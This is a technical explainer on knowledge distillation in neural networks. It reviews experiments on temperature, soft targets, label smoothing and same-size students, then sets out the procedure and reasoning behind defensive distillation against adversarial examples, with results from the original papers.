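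The argument for matching the teacher's logits is that even those for unlikely classes may contain something the teacher learned. Ba and Caruana give the example of a teacher whose logits are 10, 20 and 30. The probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and nearly 1, so a student trained on them would concentrate on the third class and easily ignore the other two. A student trained on the logits has to learn all three. Ba and Caruana got better results this way than by training on the ordinary probabilities. They also wanted the student to distinguish logits of 10, 20 and 30 from −10, 0 and 10, which give identical probabilities. This argument is weaker, since the teacher's training loss is also identical in the two cases.

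Hinton and colleagues tested the choice of temperature on the MNIST digits. For students with 300 or more units in each of their two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. For students with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. They took this as strong evidence that ignoring the very negative logits can help when the student is much too small to capture all of the teacher's knowledge.

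The teacher's quality also matters. Kim and colleagues trained students on a teacher's outputs alone, without hard labels. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent. The poor teacher had made only ten passes through its training images and classified just 54% of them correctly.

| Student's training | CIFAR-100, good teacher | CIFAR-100, poor teacher | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, no teacher | 72.68 | 72.68 | 76.28 |
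| Soft targets, T = 1 | 72.90 | 51.36 | – |
| Soft targets, T = 5 | 74.88 | 50.11 | – |
| Soft targets, T = 20 | 75.15 | 49.69 | 77.52 |
| Direct logit matching | 75.54 | 49.20 | 75.84 |

With the good teacher on CIFAR-100, the student improved as it matched the logits more closely. With the poor teacher, closer matching made the student worse, as one would expect if it also passes on more of the teacher's errors. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training images, temperatures of 1 or below again worked best. On ImageNet, direct matching did worse than using no teacher at all, even with a strong teacher. Noise in the very negative logits could explain this, since most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are irrelevant to any given photograph, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

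### Choosing a temperature

Developers usually choose T by trying several values or copying one from an earlier paper. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, tested nine temperatures from 1 to 40 with different teachers, students, data sets and training schedules. They compared the original method, in which the teacher and student share one fixed temperature, with seven newer ways of using the teacher's outputs, and found that none of the seven was consistently better.

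The best temperature depended heavily on the teacher. When the teacher had first trained on ImageNet and then briefly on the task itself, and the student trained for a long time, accuracy usually rose with temperature up to about T = 10 and changed little above that. When the teacher had learned the task from scratch, T = 1 was often best. The proposed explanation is that general pretraining gives the teacher useful knowledge of how classes relate, and that long specialised training erodes it. High temperatures also did worse on a set of car models, which ImageNet covers only with broad classes such as "passenger car".

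The best temperature also depended on the length of training. With plain gradient descent, low temperatures gave better students after short runs, but higher ones overtook them in longer runs. AdamW, a widely used variant that adapts the size of its steps, was much less sensitive to temperature. Cho and Hariharan's ImageNet students did about equally well at T = 4 and T = 20 when distillation ran throughout training, but slightly better at T = 20 when distillation stopped early.

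In Frank and Davis's experiments, the soft targets looked almost uniform at T = 10 and above, with differences of less than 0.0001 among the least likely classes. Even these differences helped the students, which did worse when the researchers made all the wrong classes equally probable or shuffled the probabilities of the less likely ones.

### Learning about examples the student never sees

If soft targets describe how a teacher generalises, a student should be able to learn from them about data it never sees. Hinton and colleagues tested this with their speech model, using only 3% of the training data, about 20 million examples. With hard labels, the model overfitted badly and classified only 44.5% of test frames correctly, even though the team stopped training early to keep accuracy from falling further. With soft targets from a model trained on all the data, the same network reached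 57.0% without early stopping. That was close to the 58.9% it reached with hard labels on the full data set, so the soft targets had passed on much of what the teacher learned from the other 97%.

In a more extreme experiment on digits, they removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the student never saw one, although the teacher had. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3, so it recognised 87% of the 3s. It could have learned this only from the probability that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits, such as a 2 with a curled lower half. *Subclass Distillation* (2020) explains the result in the same way.

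Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for the class 3 was much too low. A bias is a constant that a network adds to a class's logit whatever the image, and the student had learned a low one for 3 because its training data contained no 3s. Raising it by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, only 14 of them on 3s, so the student now got 98.6% of the 3s right. The correction fixed 119 errors on 3s and added 22 on other digits. The student trained on all ten digits at T = 20 had made 74 errors.

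The team also trained a student on 7s and 8s alone. It misclassified 47.3% of the test digits, but that fell to 13.2% when the team reduced its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6. The student had therefore learned to recognise most examples of the other eight digits from images of only two.

Hinton and colleagues tuned both corrections for the best result on the test set, which a developer could not do in practice. Javed and Shafait (2018), in *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning*, calculated a correction without test data. They added up the probability that each class received in the student's training targets, then scaled down the student's predictions for classes with a high total and scaled up the others. Their student, trained at T = 2 without any images of the digits 0 to 4, did poorly on those digits. With the correction, it classified nearly all of them correctly and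 did no worse on the rest.

The bias was smaller at T = 5 than at T = 2, because a higher temperature gives the missing classes more probability. The method still needs images that resemble the missing class in some way. Javed and Shafait give the example of an animal classifier whose new training images all show land animals. The teacher would give "whale" a probability near zero on all of them, so the student would become biased against whales.

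*Subclass Distillation* withheld the answer from the student in a different way. The teacher learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and divided each group into five subclasses of its own. The student was trained only on how the teacher distributed probability within each group, with no information about how it split probability between the two groups. The student still learned to tell the groups apart, with an error rate of 2.06%, against 1.57% for a student trained without this restriction.

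In all these experiments, the missing examples had something in common with the ones the student saw. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed that connection. They placed points at random on a plane, randomly assigned each point one of three labels, and trained a teacher until it had memorised them all. A student then trained on 60% of the points. It labelled about 30% of the remaining points correctly when trained with hard labels, which is no better than guessing, and about 50% when trained with the teacher's soft targets. The data had no pattern to learn, so the student must have learned part of the teacher's particular way of dividing the plane.

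They found the same effect with addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero on reaching 113. Some teachers had memorised their training sums without learning the rule. At T = 10, students that saw enough of those sums answered the rest perfectly, but did no better than their teachers on sums the teachers had never seen. At T = 0.1, where soft targets are almost hard labels, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher, and some learned the rule their teachers had missed.

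## Is class similarity the reason soft targets help?

Students trained on a teacher's probabilities often do better than students trained on hard labels. The usual explanation, from Hinton and colleagues, is that the probabilities for the wrong classes help the student by showing which classes resemble each other. But soft targets also differ from hard labels in other ways, so the presence of similarity information and the improvement in students don't establish that one causes the other.

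Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a BMW probabilities of 0.90 for BMW, 0.08 for garbage truck and 0.02 for carrot. This soft target differs from a hard label in three ways. It gives the correct class a probability below 1, the size of that shortfall varies between photographs, and it splits the remaining 0.10 unevenly, with four times as much for garbage truck as for carrot. Only the uneven split reflects class similarity, but any of the three differences could be the reason soft targets help the student.

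Similarities between classes can teach a student something, as shown by the digit students that recognised 3s without having seen any. But those students had no other information about 3s, whereas an ordinary student has thousands of labelled examples.

### Softening every label equally

Label smoothing softens the targets without a teacher. It takes a small share α of the probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes:

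$$y'_i = (1-\alpha)\,y_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, for every image. These targets contain no information about which classes look alike, yet they often improve accuracy. They act as regularisation because the loss rises once the network's probability for the correct class passes 0.91, whereas with hard labels more confidence in the correct class always lowers the loss.

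Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* that label smoothing is closely related to distillation. At T = 1, training on both the hard label $y$ and the teacher's probabilities $p$, with weight $\alpha$ on the teacher, amounts to training on the single target $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha p$. Label smoothing is the special case where the teacher gives every class the same probability.

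They suspected that distillation works largely for the same reason, and tested this with weak teachers. One was a ResNet18 that had made a single pass through the CIFAR-100 training images and classified only 15.48% of the test images correctly. It still raised the accuracy of its student, a small network called MobileNetV2, from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet18 raised it only slightly more, to 71.05%. Weak networks could even improve stronger ones. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 75.87% to 77.28% with MobileNetV2 as its teacher.

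This seems to contradict the results of Kim, Oh and colleagues, whose students lost more than 20 points when they learned from a teacher with 54% accuracy. But those students learned only from the teacher's outputs, while the students of Yuan and colleagues also trained on the hard labels, which supplied the right answers.

Even a teacher with 15% accuracy does far better than chance on a hundred classes, so its outputs may still reflect that a maple looks more like an oak than like a bus. Yuan and colleagues therefore also replaced the teacher with an artificial one that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct class and divides the rest equally among the others. They softened its outputs at a temperature of 20 or more. At T = 20, with a hundred classes, the correct class gets 1.6% and every other class just under 1%. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting networks in per cent.

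| Data and network | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Made-up teacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.38 | 69.32 | 70.88 | 71.05 |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34 | 70.83 | 72.09 | 72.05 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 75.87 | 77.26 | 77.36 | 77.19 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 69.84 | 70.02 | 70.24 | 70.40 |

The made-up teacher's results were within 0.2 points of the real one's in every row, although it conveyed no information about which classes are similar. It limits the student's logits. A student that matches it exactly puts the correct class's logit 9.2 above all the others, and a larger gap would make the match worse.

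Plain label smoothing gave MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 only about a third of the gain they got from a real teacher, so how the targets are softened matters even when they carry no class similarities. The ranking of the methods also varies between studies. In *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020) trained their own version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing cut its error from 24.18% to 20.94%, but distillation from a pretrained copy of the same network, another of Yuan and colleagues' methods, cut it only to 22.88%.

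### Teachers trained on smoothed labels

Softening alone does not explain why soft targets help. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared an MNIST teacher trained on hard labels with one trained with label smoothing, which removes information about class similarity. The label-smoothed teacher had a lower error (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error (0.91% against 0.74%).

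Label smoothing trains a network to give all wrong classes the same probability. A 2 that looks a little like a 3 and a 2 that looks a little like a 7 then end up with nearly the same logits. To measure how much information is lost, Müller and colleagues took 600 training images from two classes and estimated how much information the difference between the two logits contains about which image was the input. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, to just over one bit. One bit is enough to identify which of the two classes an image belongs to, and the hard label already provides that.

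Dropout may explain part of the difference in the MNIST comparison, because the first teacher used it and the second did not. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion as the MNIST comparison. Students of a teacher trained on hard labels beat students trained with label smoothing and no teacher, at every temperature tested. Students of teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than those without a teacher, and sometimes did worse.

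*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputed the finding, reporting that students of smoothed teachers did as well as other students or better, and that a more accurate teacher generally produced a better student whether or not it was trained with label smoothing. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced the disagreement to temperature. In their experiments, smoothed teachers produced good students at low temperatures, but raising the temperature undid the benefit. This explanation fits the MNIST result, since Müller and colleagues matched logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature. It fits their CIFAR-10 result less well, because distillation from the smoothed teachers used T = 1.

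*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) provides more recent evidence from language models, comparing distillation with label smoothing token by token. Distillation from a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters helped most on tokens that are hard to predict, whereas label smoothing should help most on easy ones, where a model tends to be overconfident. The paper measured the benefit of distillation but only calculated the benefit of label smoothing from a formula, so it goes too far in claiming to definitively refute the idea that distillation is merely a similar kind of regularisation. Still, an even spread of probability contains no information about which words are plausible in a particular sentence, and a student needs that information when the next word is hard to predict.

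### Estimating the true probabilities

Some images are ambiguous, and a hard label doesn't show this. The blurry photograph, for example, is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. If a student currently gives "shirt" a probability of 80%, training should lower it a little.

| Target | Gradient on the shirt logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label "shirt" (60% of the time) | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0.22 |
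| Hard label "T-shirt" (40% of the time) | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 1.61 |
| True probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.78 |

If the label happens to be "shirt", training pushes the student in the wrong direction, and if it is "T-shirt", the push is four times too strong. The soft target gives the average of the two pushes every time. With enough similar photographs, the errors from hard labels cancel out, but a student trained on few examples fits some of the noise.

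Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) proved the general result in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. For any fixed model, the loss computed with the true class probabilities has the same expected value as the loss computed with hard labels, and its variance is never higher. The variances are equal only if, for every image, the model's loss is the same for all the labels the image could have, as it is when only one label is possible. In a test on artificial data with known probabilities, students trained on those probabilities were more accurate than students trained on hard labels, especially when there were few examples.

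A real teacher can only estimate the true probabilities. Let $R$ be a student's expected loss on new data and $\tilde R$ its loss on *N* training examples with the teacher's probabilities $p^t$ as targets. If teacher and student train on separate examples, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\mathbb{V}\big[p^t(x)\cdot \ell(x)\big] + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p^t(x) - p^*(x)\rVert\big)^2$$

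where $p^*$ is the true probabilities and $\ell(x)$ lists the student's loss for each possible label. The first term shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and more examples for the student do not reduce it.

By this standard, a good teacher has good probabilities but need not be the most accurate. Menon and colleagues showed this by distorting the true probabilities in their artificial data without changing which class was most probable. The most extreme distortions changed a probability of 0.80 to 0.97 or 0.51. All these teachers were equally accurate, but the undistorted one produced the best students.

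They then trained CIFAR-100 teachers with between 8 and 56 layers. Accuracy kept rising with depth, but beyond 14 layers the probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best 8-layer student. Cho and Hariharan had attributed the weak students of strong teachers to the student's limited capacity, and this result offers another reason. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) may offer a third. It compared the outputs of small and large teachers on sample images and found that the large ones' probabilities for the wrong classes varied less, although the classes stayed in roughly the same order. At a given temperature, a large teacher would then show less clearly which classes are similar.

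The statistical account also explains why temperature helps, since networks are often overconfident and a moderate T corrects for that. With a 32-layer teacher, the teacher's probabilities were most accurate at T = 2, and the student was most accurate at T = 3. But the account does not easily explain why much higher temperatures also work. At T = 20, the BMW photograph's probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which are not sensible estimates of how likely the photograph is to show a garbage truck or a carrot.

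The account also does not explain why soft targets help with clear images. For a sharp photograph of a BMW, the true probability of "BMW" is 1, which is the same as the hard label. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that the original analysis did not explain why a lower distilled loss should make the student more accurate, and credits later work with justifying that step. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) finds that distillation removes only part of the variance in training, because an imperfect teacher also shifts the average direction of the updates.

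### Students the same size as their teachers

If the student has the same architecture as the teacher, differences in size cannot explain any gain. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained networks normally, then used each to teach a copy with new random weights, without raising the temperature. On CIFAR-100, four DenseNets (networks in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones) had error rates of 16.87% to 18.25%. Their students, trained only on the teachers' outputs, had error rates of 16.00% to 16.95%.

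The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, five of eight students improved on their teachers and three did slightly worse. Two small language models also improved, but only when they trained on the actual next words as well as the teacher's probabilities.

Furlanello and colleagues tested whether soft targets help only by giving some images more weight than others. When a teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 instead of 1, the student's gradient on that class is smaller, much as if the image counted for less. In one control, they trained students on hard labels but weighted each image by the teacher's confidence. In another, they kept the teacher's probability for its top class and randomly shuffled the remaining probabilities among the other classes. The table gives the errors on CIFAR-100 in per cent.

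| DenseNet, approximate parameters | Teacher | Full soft targets | Wrong classes shuffled | Hard labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

On average, full soft targets cut the error by 1.0 point, shuffled ones by 0.4 and confidence weighting by 0.1. More than half of the gain therefore depended on assigning the probabilities to the right classes, which is the best evidence here that similarities matter. Class similarity does not explain the remaining 0.4 points.

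Individual rows are less reliable than the averages. When the team distilled the smallest teacher again from different starting weights, the student's error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%, and most of its advantage over the shuffled version disappeared. The paper's text says that confidence weighting improved three of the four networks, but the table shows that two improved, one tied and one got worse.

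Weighting by confidence looks even less promising next to the method that Kim, Ji and colleagues proposed, which does roughly the opposite. They used a network's own predictions from the previous pass through the data as its teacher. Their analysis multiplies an example's usual gradient by

$$1 - \alpha\,\frac{\gamma_{t-1}}{\gamma_t}$$

where γ is the probability that the network gives to all the wrong classes together, before and after the latest pass. Let α be 0.4. If an easy image goes from 0.2 to 0.1, it keeps 20% of its gradient, while a hard one that stays at 0.6 keeps 60%. Hard images thus count for relatively more, and the method still lowered ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-100 from 24.18% to 20.82%. Two opposite ways of weighting examples can hardly both be the reason distillation works.

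A student can outperform the teacher it imitates, and it is still unclear why. One proposed explanation is based on gradient descent's tendency to fit the strongest patterns in the data first, which makes a teacher's probabilities somewhat cleaner than noisy labels. According to *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023), the student exaggerates this tendency, so it can do better than its teacher even though its confidence levels differ from the teacher's.

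Furlanello and colleagues found that repeating the process stopped helping after a few generations. Cho and Hariharan ran five generations on CIFAR-10. With a wider network, the last student had a lower error than the same network trained from scratch (6.10% against 6.43%), but with an 8-layer ResNet its error was higher (13.47% against 12.57%). An ensemble of all the generations also did worse than an ordinary ensemble of the same number of networks.

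### Features that one network misses

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) attributed the gains to features that a single network fails to learn. A network can recognise a car by its wheels, windows or headlights. Most photographs show all of these, so a network that has learned only wheels and windows already classifies most of the training set correctly. It can memorise the few cars that show only headlights, after which its loss is too low for training to teach it what headlights look like. Which features a network misses depends on its random starting weights, so an ensemble misses far fewer than a single network.

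A soft target can expose the student to a feature it hasn't learned. If the headlights in one photograph of a car look a little like a cat's eyes, a teacher that has learned to detect headlights will give "cat" a small probability for that photograph. The student has to learn about headlights too in order to reproduce that probability.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for a simplified network and for artificial data in which some images show only one of a class's features. A single network gets about half of these images wrong, while an ensemble and a student distilled from the ensemble get almost none wrong. A student distilled from a single teacher with the same architecture gets about a quarter wrong, because it learns features from the teacher as well as those it would have learned anyway.

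This is a more precise version of the similarity argument. It relies on a particular car resembling a cat in one respect, rather than on cars in general resembling cats. It is consistent with the finding that students do worse when the wrong classes are in random order. But it depends on an assumption about how features are distributed in real photographs, and it cannot explain why a made-up teacher that had learned no features did as well as a real one.

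### Consequences for same-size distillation

Class similarity is therefore only one cause of the improvement. The made-up teacher shows that a student can gain as much without it, but the shuffled DenseNets show that students do use it when a real teacher provides it. Regularisation, less noisy targets and missing features can all contribute in the same training run, and how much each contributes depends on the data, the temperature and whether the student also sees hard labels.

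A student of the same size is not guaranteed to improve. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reviews results for linear models, where distillation cannot beat direct training if there are more examples than parameters, but can reduce the error if there are fewer examples and the teacher is well chosen. Deep networks often have more parameters than examples. The statistical argument is weaker, though, if teacher and student train on the same images, because a teacher that has fitted its training set almost perfectly gives probabilities close to the hard labels, even for ambiguous images.

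Defensive distillation also uses a student with the same architecture as its teacher, but its purpose is to resist adversarial examples. The experiments above measured accuracy only on ordinary images, where the DenseNets gained about one percentage point. If a distilled network were harder to fool, class similarities would not necessarily be the reason. The obvious comparison is with the same network trained with label smoothing, which softens the targets without including class similarities.

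## Defensive distillation: the procedure and the argument for it

Defensive distillation trains a teacher network on a set of images, then trains a student network on the same images with the teacher's outputs as labels. Papernot and colleagues, who proposed it in 2015, gave both networks the same architecture because they wanted a network that was harder to fool, not a smaller one.

Few defences existed at the time. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that networks built from radial basis functions resisted alterations better. These functions respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, but using them means redesigning the network. Gu and Rigazio had placed a second network in front of the classifier to clean up its input. This network removed much of the adversarial noise, but an attacker could attack the two networks as one.

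### Four requirements for a defence

Papernot and colleagues set out what a defence against adversarial examples should achieve:

- **Little change to the architecture.** A new design would need a study of its own before anyone could rely on it.
- **No loss of accuracy.** They ruled out weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because they expected it to make the network fit its data poorly.
- **No slowdown in use.** Longer training is easier to accept, since the developer pays for it once.
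- **Protection fairly close to the training images.** People can easily spot an image that resembles nothing in the training set. But making a network insensitive to infinitely small changes is not enough either, because attackers make larger ones.

A student with the teacher's architecture automatically meets the requirements on design and speed, because it has the same layers and takes the same computation to run. The developer does have to train two networks to get it. Only experiments could show whether the student meets the other two requirements.

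### The procedure

1. Choose a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100, and train the teacher on the hard labels with its softmax at that temperature.
2. Run every training image through the teacher, still at T, and replace the image's hard label with the teacher's probabilities.
3. Train the student, a second network with the same architecture, on the relabelled images, again at T.
4. Discard the teacher and run the student at T = 1.

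Apart from the size of the student, defensive distillation differs from the usual compression procedure in two ways. The teacher also trains at the high temperature, and the student trains without the hard labels.

Returning to T = 1 doesn't change any prediction, because the classes keep their order at every temperature. It changes only the probabilities and the gradients that an attacker computes from them.

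### A measure of robustness

To compare networks, Papernot and colleagues defined robustness as the average size of the smallest change that causes an error:

$$\rho(F) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Delta(x,F)\big], \qquad \Delta(x,F) = \min_r \{\lVert r\rVert : F(x+r) \neq F(x)\}$$

Here $F(x)$ is the class that network *F* predicts for image *x*, and *r* is a change to the image. $\Delta$ is the radius of the disc around an image within which the prediction stays the same. The average is over the kind of images the network will process in use. If changing the network's prediction on three images takes at least 10, 20 and 60 altered pixels, its robustness on them is 30 pixels.

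A classifier that put every image in the same class would have unlimited robustness, so the measure means little without the network's accuracy. Robustness is also hard to compute, because nobody can search every possible change to an image. Researchers instead run an attack and record the smallest successful change it finds. The true minimum may be smaller, so a network will look more robust than it is if the attack works badly on it.

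### The argument in four premises

The case for the defence runs as follows:

1. Attackers rely on large input gradients, so a defence should make the gradients smaller.
2. A high temperature makes them smaller.
3. The reduction stays in the student's weights when T returns to 1.
4. Soft targets keep the student from fitting its training images too tightly, so it treats the images around them more consistently.

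Papernot and colleagues called their analysis an initial step, not a definitive argument. They derived a formula for the effect of temperature, but described the claim about the weights as an intuition. They supported the claim about soft targets with a theorem but did not prove that the theorem applied.

#### Attacks and gradients

When the input gradient is large, a small change to the image produces a large change in the output, which makes an adversarial example easy to find. The defence also assumes that a small gradient makes one hard to find. This holds for attacks that follow the gradient, but the network may still misclassify images a little further away, because the gradient describes only an image's immediate surroundings. The fourth requirement reflects the same limitation. Papernot and colleagues rejected an earlier method of penalising gradients partly because it constrains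 the network only very near the training examples.

#### How temperature changes the gradient

The input gradients of all the class probabilities together form a table called the Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of class and pixel. At temperature T, the probability of class *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{g}, \qquad g = \sum_l e^{z_l/T}$$

Each logit depends on the pixels. Let $d_i$ be the rate at which the logit of class *i* changes as one pixel, *x*, gets brighter. The numerator then changes at the rate $d_i e^{z_i/T}/T$, and *g* changes at the sum of these rates over all the classes. The quotient rule combines them:

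$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{T}\,p_i\,(d_i - \bar d), \qquad \bar d = \sum_k p_k d_k$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average rate for all the classes, weighted by their probabilities.

In the formula for the Jacobian, the temperature T appears both in the leading factor 1/T and inside the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues concluded that raising T while the logits stay fixed reduces the absolute value of every entry.

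That is true once T is large, but not at every step on the way. Take the photograph of a BMW with logits of 10, 6 and 0 for BMW, garbage truck and carrot. Suppose that brightening one pixel lowers the BMW's logit at a rate of 1, raises the garbage truck's at the same rate and leaves the carrot's alone. The formula then gives these values for the garbage truck:

| Temperature | Probability | Gradient of the probability |
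|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.0034 |

From T = 1 to T = 5 the gradient doubles, because the garbage truck's probability grows faster than 1/T shrinks. From T = 20 to T = 100 the probability barely changes, so the gradient falls about fivefold, as 1/T does.

#### The return to T = 1

If a student finished training at T = 100 with these same logits, its gradient would be 0.0034 during training but would rise to 0.035 in use, at T = 1, exactly the gradient of an ordinary network with those logits. The defence therefore works only if high-temperature training gives the student different weights that keep its gradients small at T = 1.

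Papernot and colleagues believed that the lower sensitivity learned in training would remain after the temperature was lowered, because lowering it doesn't change the weights and only makes the probabilities more extreme without reordering the classes. They added that this needed further formal analysis. This step is the weakest part of the argument. The derivation holds the logits fixed, but training can change them, so the derivation can't be used to predict the student's final weights.

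#### Soft targets and generalisation

Training on hard labels pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, even for an 8 whose strokes partly resemble a 3. Papernot and colleagues thought this made networks overconfident, and expected a student trained on soft targets to fit individual images less tightly.

They supported this with a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. It covers any learning method that nearly reaches the lowest possible training loss and is also stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model's loss on any input. Such a method generalises, in that its loss on new examples approaches the best achievable as the amount of training data grows. Papernot and colleagues argued that distillation at a suitable temperature is stable because teachers trained on two data sets that differ in one example would give nearly the same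 soft targets.

They acknowledged that they had not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. Training a deep network can lead to many different solutions, so students trained on similar targets may still differ. The theorem also concerns new examples from the same source as the training data, and they noted that the adversarial examples attackers construct need not come from that source. A network can generalise very well and still be easy to fool. Without the defence, their digit classifier got 99.51% of ordinary test images right, but about 96% of the attacks on it succeeded.

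A student that matched its soft targets perfectly would compute the same function as its teacher and be just as easy to fool. Papernot and colleagues recognised this and attributed the student's advantage to imperfect training on a finite set of images. Stanton and colleagues later found that students usually don't match their teachers' outputs exactly, but that alone is no reason to expect a student to be more robust.

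### The attack used in the tests

The team tested the defence with an attack of its own. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had designed it to change as few pixels as possible, each by a large amount. It is a targeted attack and requires access to the network's weights. On digits it works like this:

1. Compute the input gradient of every class's output.
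2. For each pair of pixels, add up their gradients for the target class (α) and for all the other classes together (β).
3. Among the pairs with positive α and negative β, choose the one with the largest value of −αβ, and set both pixels to full brightness.
4. Repeat until the network predicts the target class or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit.

The attack changes pixels in pairs because few single pixels both raise the target class and lower the others. For example, brightening one pixel might raise the target class by 5 but also raise the others by 0.1, while brightening a second might lower the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9, which gives the pair a score of about 26.6 (4.5 × 5.9).

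The attack made an undefended digit classifier output the chosen class in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts. A successful attempt altered 32 of the 784 pixels on average and took less than a second.

The defence paper set a limit of 112 altered pixels per digit image, or 14.29% of the pixels. The limit came from a test in which Papernot and colleagues showed altered digits to participants recruited online. Participants named about 90% of the digits correctly when no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% when more had changed.

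The original attack took its gradients from the logits, because gradients taken through the softmax were too extreme to be a good guide. The version used against distilled networks took them from the softmax probabilities instead. The team confirmed this to Carlini and Wagner, who report it in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016).

### Attack success at different temperatures

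Papernot and colleagues trained one network on MNIST digits and one on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Both had nine layers: four convolutional, two that shrink the image, two fully connected and the softmax. Without the defence, they correctly classified 99.51% of test images on MNIST and 80.95% on CIFAR-10. For each version of each network, the team took 100 test images and tried to alter each one so that the network would assign it to each of the nine wrong classes in turn, 900 attempts in all. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

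| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 91.00 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67.00 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 47.56 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 50 | 1.45 | 6.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

At T = 100, only 4 of the 900 attempts on MNIST digits succeeded, and 46 of the 900 on CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST, the higher temperatures differ by only a handful of attempts, too few to show much about which temperature is best. In the paper's text, the success rate on CIFAR-10 falls from 89.9% to 16.76% at T = 20, whereas its table lists 87.89% and 18.23%. This discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

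The row for T = 1 isolates the effect of the soft targets, because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities but neither network used a raised temperature. The attack succeeded slightly less often on digits and slightly more often on photographs, so soft targets without a high temperature gave almost no protection. The paper doesn't report the opposite test, in which a network is trained on hard labels at T = 100 and then run at T = 1. That test would have shown whether the temperature could protect the network without any distillation.

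Defensive distillation changed accuracy only slightly. At T = 20, the CIFAR-10 student classified 81.39% of test images correctly, a little more than the undefended network. The MNIST student classified 99.05% of test digits correctly, though it made nearly twice as many errors as the undefended network (95 in 10,000, up from 49). Over all the temperatures tested, accuracy fell by less than 1.28 points on MNIST and changed by at most 1.37 points on CIFAR-10.

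### Gradients, robustness and confidence

The team then measured the gradients directly on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the number of images with an average gradient above 0.001 from 4,763 to 172, and increased the number with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908. Papernot and colleagues summarised this as a reduction by factors of more than $10^{30}$.

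This confirms that the gradients shrank, but the derivation doesn't explain the size of the reduction. At T = 100, the factor 1/T accounts for only a hundredfold reduction, and only while the network runs at that temperature. Something else must have caused the other 28 orders of magnitude. The team also computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent numbers much smaller than $10^{-40}$, and Carlini and Wagner later found that most gradients of a distilled network round to zero in that format.

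To measure robustness, the team ran the attack on all the test images and averaged the smallest number of values it had to alter. On MNIST, robustness rose from 1.55% of the pixels (about 12) to 13.79% (about 108) at T = 20. On CIFAR-10, where each pixel has three colour values that the attack can alter separately, it rose from 0.39% of the values (about 12) to 2.56% (about 79) at T = 50.

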